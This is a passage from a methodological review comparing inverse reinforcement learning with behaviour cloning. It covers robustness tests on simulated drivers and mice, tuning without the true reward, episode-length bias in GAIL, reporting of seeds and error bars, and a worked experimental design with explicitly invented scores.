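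The reward learner assumed that the driver plans five steps ahead to maximise a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from other cars, and it learned the weights. The action predictor was a neural network that made no such assumption. The robot planned its own route using one of the two models, and the model's score was the reward the robot earned. An experimenter could also use this score with real drivers, because it doesn't require knowing the driver's reward.

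When the simulated driver fitted the reward learner's assumptions exactly, the reward learner did best and needed the least data. A network trained on the same recordings never learned to pass. A network that gathered new data while the robot drove almost caught up, but needed about 100 times as much. The experimenters then changed the driver and compared the reward learner with this interactive network:

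| Change to the driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Can't see into blind spots, dislikes cars in blind spots, or swerves early | Reward learner ahead |
| Turns and accelerates less sharply | Both do worse; reward learner still ahead |
| Judges distance differently in different directions | Network overtakes after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Network overtakes at 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind | Network far ahead with the most data |

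With the short-sighted driver, the reward learner stopped improving after about 250 samples. It would have beaten the network in a test with 250 samples but lost to it in a test with 1,000.

The results in the first row are weak evidence about robustness, because those changes rarely affected what happened in this scenario. The network also had the advantage of being able to gather data by interacting with the driver, while the reward learner used only recordings but was given the relevant features. In a separate test, Choudhury and colleagues trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the changed drivers without retraining. The reward learner did better in every case, including those in which a retrained network would have won.

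### Recordings of real animals

With real recordings, researchers often compare only models of the same kind. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) used recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. Its reward learner, PRISM, infers several rewards. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, estimates which reward the mouse is pursuing. When PRISM used three rewards, they seemed to correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring.

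PRISM's held-out log-likelihood (log-loss with the sign reversed) was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier model with switching rewards. This means PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL. The other two models in the mouse comparison also infer rewards, so the result doesn't show whether a recurrent network could predict the moves equally well without inferring rewards. PRISM's network also receives the current action along with the current state. If the test uses the network's output to predict that same action, the input already contains part of the answer.

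*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025), by contrast, compared action predictors but included no reward learner. It gave a language model each animal's earlier choices as a string of symbols and had it predict the next one. For seven mice in a decision task, the language model predicted better than GLM-HMM, a specialised model that infers hidden strategies but no reward. The improvement was limited for rats still learning a harder task. Since the two papers use different animals and tasks, their scores can't be combined to compare reward learners with action predictors.

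### Holding out people and tasks

Holding out whole episodes, as recommended earlier for choosing γ, is often not enough. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of human travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that after a random split by trip, the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both the training and the held-out data.

In *Representing short-term movement to reveal animal identity and learning progress* (2026), a neural network identified the animal from a short stretch of movement 66% of the time. A flexible action predictor could therefore recognise an individual and repeat its habits. In the labyrinth study, ten mice produced 238 segments, or about 24 each. If a mouse's segments are split between the training and test sets, the training data include other parts of the test mouse's run.

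Holding out whole individuals supports claims about new individuals. It also avoids overstating the sample size, because ten mice are a sample of ten however many steps they take. The movement study resamples whole animals to calculate its confidence intervals for this reason. But this split can't expose an error that the model makes about everyone. If most people procrastinate like Alice, a model that mistakes procrastination for indifference may predict new people just as well.

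Holding out tasks is a better test of whether a reward transfers. Tran and colleagues cite a reward learner trained on taxi routes in Shanghai that could predict routes to destinations missing from its training data. They add that this doesn't show the reward would transfer to another city or a new transport policy. The comparison is fair only if the action predictor also receives the new destination as an input.

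### Natural changes in the environment

New tolls, road closures and bus services sometimes create natural experiments for testing transfer. Tran and colleagues recommend fitting a model to behaviour before the change and predicting behaviour afterwards without refitting.

Suppose a driver takes a free road for 20 minutes instead of a toll road that takes 15 minutes and costs £2. If only time and money matter, the driver values a minute at less than 40p. If the toll then falls to £1 and the driver switches, they value a minute at between 20p and 40p. If they stay on the free road, they value it at less than 20p. Observing choices after a change like this can narrow down the reward further than more recordings from before the change could.

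The same example shows the limits. A driver who keeps the same route out of habit, or who hasn't heard about the lower toll, seems to value time less than they really do. Other drivers may switch and slow traffic on the toll road, so a model that uses the old travel times can fail even with the right reward. If tolls never varied in the training data, neither kind of model can learn their effect from the data alone. Tran and colleagues find that tests with interventions are still scarce, and caution that predicting the response correctly doesn't by itself show how much people gained or lost.

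### Stated preferences

Researchers can also ask people what they want. Bob might say he wishes he could stop smoking, and Alice might say the paper matters to her. Their answers can favour one of two explanations that predict the same choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, though, answering a question is another action, so treating the answer as evidence of a preference is a normative assumption.

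Answers can also be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and others in which the order of questions changed how people described their values. Steinhardt and Evans mention giving more weight to choices that people make after careful thought, expert advice or a trial period. A researcher can check whether a learned reward ranks options as people do when asked, but can test a cloned policy only on which option they would choose.

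A physiological measurement can help check an inferred reward when the expert is an animal that can't answer questions. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of freely exploring mice and compared them with measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so the inferred reward accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in dopamine. This is some independent support for the inferred reward, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody knows how strongly the mice's true reward would correlate with dopamine.

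### Simulated experts fitted to the recordings

A researcher can also fit a model with a reward to the real data, treat that reward as the truth and generate new recordings from the model. If the new dataset matches the real one in size and in the situations it covers, the researcher can compute performance gaps and reward distances under realistic conditions. Tran and colleagues suggest changing the road network in such simulations while keeping the preferences fixed.

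This shows whether a method could recover the reward from that much data if people behaved like the simulator. It can't show that people do behave that way, and the choice of simulator can determine which method does best, as it did with Choudhury and colleagues' short-sighted driver.

A safer approach is to fit several experts that predict the real recordings about equally well. For Alice, one could be a procrastinator who cares about the task and another a noisy planner who doesn't. If a method recovers only one expert's reward, the real recordings give little reason to trust the reward it infers for Alice.

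## How should a fair comparison be designed and reported?

Experimenters can avoid most of the problems in the earlier sections by making seven decisions before they train any models:

1. State the purpose. A model can predict an expert's actions well and still do the expert's task badly, so "better" means little until the experimenter says what the model is for.
2. Choose a score that fits the purpose, such as log-loss for prediction, the performance gap for doing the task, or a STARC distance for recovering a reward. An experimenter who chooses afterwards can pick whichever score favours a new method.
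3. Fix the access level, including access for the solver that turns a reward into a policy. Otherwise, extra information can look like better learning.
4. Give every method the same recordings. Two sets of four episodes may cover different states, so an equal number isn't enough.
5. Give every method the same tuning budget. A method that gets more attempts has more chances of a good result.
6. Vary one assumption at a time. If the expert's randomness and the discount factor change together, nobody can tell which one changed the ranking.
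7. Report cost and spread. A small lead may not justify ten times the computing time, and it may disappear when someone repeats the training.

Training the methods on the same recordings can still put one at a disadvantage. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, followed a common practice and kept only every 20th step of each simulated robot demonstration, so ten episodes of 1,000 steps provide 500 state-action pairs. Behavioral cloning loses 95% of its training data, while an adversarial method can still collect its own steps in the simulator. Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, kept every step because they saw little practical reason to discard any. They note that researchers discard steps to make the task harder for cloning.

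A ranking of methods based on demonstrations from trained programs may also not hold for demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward formula worked best with demonstrations from trained programs, whereas GAIL's worked best with human demonstrations, though they had human demonstrations for only two tasks.

### Tuning without the true reward

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the network size. Researchers usually choose them by training many versions and keeping the one with the highest true return. But an imitation learner is supposed to work without the true reward, and a user who had that reward could train a policy on it directly.

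*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) shows that the practice has continued. A search program tried many settings for each method and evaluated each training run ten times, with ten episodes per evaluation. It kept the settings with the highest average reward in any one evaluation. This also favors lucky results, because even if a policy had stopped changing, the highest of ten such averages would typically be about 1.5 standard errors above its true average.

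Hussenot and colleagues measured how much this kind of tuning matters. They trained behaviour cloning, an adversarial method and a third method called PWIL on nine simulated robot tasks, using 100 settings and five random seeds for each method and task. They then simulated 100 users, who each tried 25 settings and kept the best according to one measure. When that measure was the true return, all three methods matched or beat the expert on almost every task. Cloning even beat the expert at turning a pen. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection, since cloning only trains a model to copy the expert. On the four tasks with a simulated hand, all three methods did much worse when users chose settings without the true reward.

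The best substitute was the distance between the states the policy visits and the states in the recordings. Users who chose both the method and its settings this way got about the same return as the expert. Action error was less reliable. Users who relied on it did about as well as if they had always chosen cloning, even where another method was better. This is probably because cloning minimises action error during training. The return under a method's own learned reward was usually even less reliable. In adversarial imitation this reward keeps changing, so returns from different runs aren't comparable.

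Settings can also be tuned on a similar task with a known reward, but this worked less well than using the state distance. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the adversarial method scored 0.08 at opening a door with settings chosen on Hopper, and 1.04 with settings chosen on the door task itself. The cloner scored 1.01 and 1.05, respectively. Cloning was less robust on HalfCheetah, where it scored 0.15 with settings chosen on the door task and 0.55 with settings chosen on HalfCheetah.

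Measuring the state distance requires running the policy, which a user with only recordings can't do. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, propose a score for this situation. It works in four steps:

1. Use successful recordings to measure how much actions differ between similar states, and set a tolerance for each state.
2. Give the policy 1 at every recorded step where its action is within the tolerance, and less where it isn't.
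3. Multiply these step scores together along the recording, so that a serious early error reduces the weight of everything after it.
4. Average the running product over the recording, then over all recordings.

Suppose a policy scores 0.2 at one step of a ten-step recording and 1 at the others. The plain average is 0.92 wherever the error occurs. The RACE score is 0.36 if the error occurs at step 3 and 0.84 if it occurs at step 9.

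Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten action predictors per task, saved 12 versions of each during training and ran every version 200 times. The rank correlation with the success rate was −0.22 for squared action error on held-out demonstrations, 0.52 for the training loss on the same demonstrations and 0.83 for RACE. The 95% interval for the loss ran from 0.01 to 0.93, so how well it tracked success varied a lot between tasks.

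RACE is also sensitive to tuning. Its correlation, averaged over several kinds of validation recordings, fell from 0.80 to 0.69 when all tasks had to use the same RACE settings. It would penalise harmless differences too. In the corridor with two doors and a trapdoor, the expert always takes the left door, so the tolerance would be zero and the model that sometimes takes the right door would score badly. The experiments compare only versions of the same action predictor, so they don't show whether RACE can rank a cloner against a reward learner.

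### How many settings should each method try?

The size of the tuning budget can decide which method wins. Suppose half of method A's settings score 0.9 and the rest 0.2, while a tenth of method B's settings score 1 and the rest 0.2. The expected best score after k random trials is

A: 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.5ᵏ

B: 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ᵏ

A is ahead of B after five trials, 0.88 to 0.53, but B is ahead after 25 trials, 0.94 to 0.90. A paper that gives its new method 25 trials and an older one five could therefore make either A or B look better, depending on which is the new method.

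For some tasks, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) estimates the expected best validation score for a fixed number of random trials, as in the example. For another, it chooses the learning rate that suits a competing method and uses it for every method. This choice can't favour the new method, though it may put it at a disadvantage. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) tunes all its methods automatically in one experimental setup and recommends trying non-adversarial methods first.

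Some settings have to be tuned together. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 policies with different combinations of over 50 choices. Some ways of preventing the adversarial classifier from overfitting performed poorly unless the classifier's learning rate was at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement-learning part. An experimenter who changes one assumption should therefore tune the related settings again. The discount factor was among the most important settings in the study, which measured performance with the true reward. The results therefore show how well each choice can do when a user has that reward for tuning.

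### Episodes that end early

In many simulated tasks, an episode ends as soon as the agent fails or succeeds, which reveals part of the reward. The documentation for *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022), an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning methods, includes a warning about this. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the episode ends when the pole falls, the learner only needs to get the sign of the reward right. A constant reward of 1 per step makes an agent keep the pole up for as long as possible, even if the learner never saw a demonstration, while a constant reward of −1 makes the agent drop it immediately. The documentation also cites an experiment in which GAIL reached a third of the expert's performance without any demonstrations.

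Orsini and colleagues observed the same effect in robot tasks where good behaviour makes episodes longer. GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. It is always positive, so it encourages long episodes. It did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, an artificial state in which an episode continues after it would normally have ended.

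According to the documentation of the imitation library, an absorbing state removes the bias but leaves the information about the ending available, so every method can exploit it equally. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes instead. By default, the library doesn't allow GAIL or AIRL to train on tasks with variable-length episodes. It does allow behaviour cloning, which learns from single steps and so can't exploit the ending.

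*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem persists. They used a language model to search for a better reward formula for adversarial imitation, and selected formulas by how closely the trained agents matched the expert's behaviour, without using the true reward. They tested the result with 16 seeds and the same settings for every formula. The robot tasks had fixed lengths, but the small arcade games didn't, because fixing their length greatly reduced performance. The new formula gives rewards between 0 and 1, so it never encourages an agent to end a game early. Chirra and colleagues suggest that AIRL did badly on the games because most of its rewards were negative. Part of the new formula's lead there may therefore come from the sign of its rewards. On the fixed-length robot tasks, its lead was less consistent,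 and its median score was slightly below AIRL's.

### Networks, seeds and plots

Network size can also affect a ranking. Orsini and colleagues found that the size of the policy network made little difference, but a larger critic, the network that estimates Q-values, helped a lot. A cloner has no critic, so giving all methods the same policy network doesn't make them equal. The experimenter should tune the network sizes for each method within a common limit and report them all. The same applies to preprocessing, because rescaling the observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm.

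*RIZE*, a preprint about a new reward-learning method, shows how reporting choices can affect a result. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025) compared their method with three others on four simulated robots, using three or ten demonstrations. They used five random seeds, listed the expert's returns and their own settings, and published their code. They report that only RIZE reached the expert's level on Humanoid, the hardest of the four.

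But the methods didn't get equal tuning. Karimi and Ebadzadeh searched systematically for good RIZE settings and used a different loss on Humanoid. The competing methods kept their existing settings in the experiments with ten demonstrations and used settings adapted from one-demonstration experiments in those with three.

The preprint's main figure shows only the best 25% of episode returns across the five seeds. Suppose one of five training runs always scores 1, the expert's level, and the other four always score 0. The average score is 0.2, but the best quarter of episodes averages 0.8. Such a plot can show whether a method ever reaches the expert's level, but not what a user should expect from a single training run.

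Karimi and Ebadzadeh also smoothed the curves and drew bands extending half a standard deviation to each side. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 1.24 standard deviations to each side, so their bands are less than half as wide. With 16 seeds, the interval would extend about 0.53 standard deviations, and their bands would be nearly right. The preprint had no cloning baseline, but the version they published in November 2025 has one, and their project page lists two more tasks.

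Experimenters can avoid these problems by plotting all episodes from all seeds and stating what the error bars mean. When a result covers several tasks, the interval should also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Kim and colleagues resampled the tasks, then the training runs within each task, and recalculated the average 10,000 times.

The reported computation should include the solver's steps as well as the reward updates. In their work on neural-network rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe a version of their method in which the solver takes two steps in the first round, three in the second, and so on. After 1,000 reward updates, the solver has taken 501,500 steps, compared with 1,000 in their single-loop version. A table that lists only reward updates would make the two versions appear to need the same amount of computation.

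### A worked design

Suppose the purpose is to do the expert's task, including after the environment changes. A suitable score is

score = [J(π̂) − J(random)] / [J(planner) − J(random)]

where J is the expected return under the true reward and the planner is an optimal policy for that reward. A random policy scores 0 and the planner scores 1. The experimenter recalculates both reference returns for each environment and each set of dynamics.

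| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| State space | A 10-by-10 grid with walls; the same map with exact positions | 2 |
| Expert | Always takes the best action; softmax over the same Q-values | 2 |
| Learner's γ | 0.9 (true); 0.99 (wrong); tuned | 3 |
| Access | Demonstrations only; also a simulator of the original and altered environments | 2 |
| Demonstrations | 4, 16, 64 or 256 episodes | 4 |
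| Dynamics in the test | Original; a strong side wind | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 192 cells for each method. Both environments have the same five actions, so only the state space differs. Every episode lasts 100 steps, and an agent that reaches the goal stays there. For each seed, the experimenter makes new recordings and gives the same ones to every method. Each larger dataset includes the next smaller one.

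The design compares a behaviour cloner, a reward learner based on maximum causal entropy, and a frequency matcher. If the reward learner has only demonstrations, it fits a transition model to them and plans with that model. The frequency matcher uses the simulator to visit states and take actions as often as the expert does, without inferring a reward. Including it separates the benefit of the simulator from the benefit of the reward.

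The reward learner applies to all 192 cells. The cloner can't use a simulator, so 96 of its cells are "not applicable". It also doesn't use γ, so its other 96 cells contain 32 different results, each repeated three times. The frequency matcher needs the simulator but not the expert's γ, so 96 of its cells are also not applicable and the other 96 contain 32 different results. Across the three methods, 192 of the 576 cells are not applicable, and the rest contain 256 different results. The experimenter should print each repeated result once.

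Three baselines make the scores easier to interpret:

- The random policy sets the zero point.
- The planner sets the value 1. In the continuous environment, the experimenter should also run the reward learner's own solver on the true reward. If that solver reaches only 0.8, then a reward learner that scores 0.78 has done nearly as well as its solver allows.
- A perfect copy of the expert shows what copying alone can achieve. If the copy still scores close to 1 in the wind, the wind is too weak to test adaptation.

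The experimenter tunes every method in the original environment and gives each one 20 trials, including any used to tune γ. The experimenter chooses settings by log-loss on held-out episodes for methods that have only demonstrations, but the state distance is the better criterion for methods with a simulator. The experimenter can tune γ by cross-validation, as Xu and colleagues did.

With ten seeds, the 256 results become 2,560. If each needed its own 20 trials, that would take 51,200 training runs, although many results can share a run. A version that needs less compute keeps the full design for the grid, where planning is fast, but drops the wrong γ and the two middle dataset sizes in the continuous environment. This cuts the reward learner's cells there from 96 to 32.

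### When no method wins everywhere

The table below contains invented scores for part of this design: the grid, the deterministic expert and the tuned γ.

| Method | Access | Original, 4 episodes | Original, 256 episodes | Wind, 4 episodes | Wind, 256 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cloner | Demonstrations | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
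| Reward learner | Demonstrations | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Frequency matcher | Demonstrations | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Cloner | Simulator | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Frequency matcher | Simulator | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Reward learner | Simulator | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Suppose results vary enough across seeds that differences of 0.05 or less count as ties. One method then ranks above another if it is ahead in at least one column and behind in none. This ranking is a partial order because it leaves some pairs of methods unranked.

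With a simulator, the reward learner ranks above the frequency matcher because they tie in the original environment and the reward learner does better in the wind. With demonstrations alone, the reward learner and the cloner can't be ranked, because the reward learner does better with four episodes and the cloner does better with 256.

If these scores were real, they would support the following sentences:

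- "With a simulator, inferring a reward helped when the dynamics changed and made no clear difference when they didn't."
- "From demonstrations alone, the reward learner did better with four episodes and the cloner did better with 256."
- "Access to a simulator improved the reward learner in all four conditions."

The results wouldn't support the claim that "reward learning beats cloning". The reward learner with a simulator never does worse than the cloner, but this comparison changes the access level as well as the method.

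An average would hide most of these differences. With demonstrations alone, the cloner and the reward learner both average 0.58, although they differ in every column. Adding small datasets to the design would put the reward learner ahead, and adding large ones would do the same for the cloner. Counting "n/a" as zero would halve the cloner's average to 0.29, even though it never failed in those cells.

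In real results, too, which method scores higher can depend on the task or the training setup. In the *imitation* benchmark, which uses fixed-length episodes and five seeds, Gleave and colleagues report a return of 2,671 for GAIL and 2,243 for cloning on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, cloning got 3,446 and GAIL 3,010. The 95% intervals don't overlap on either robot, so neither method ranks above the other overall. The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues discovered averaged higher than GAIL's with three of the five ways of regularising the classifier and lower with the other two.

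A partial order can still be enough to choose a method. In the invented example, someone with four demonstrations, no simulator and an environment that won't change needs to look at only one column, and should choose the reward learner.
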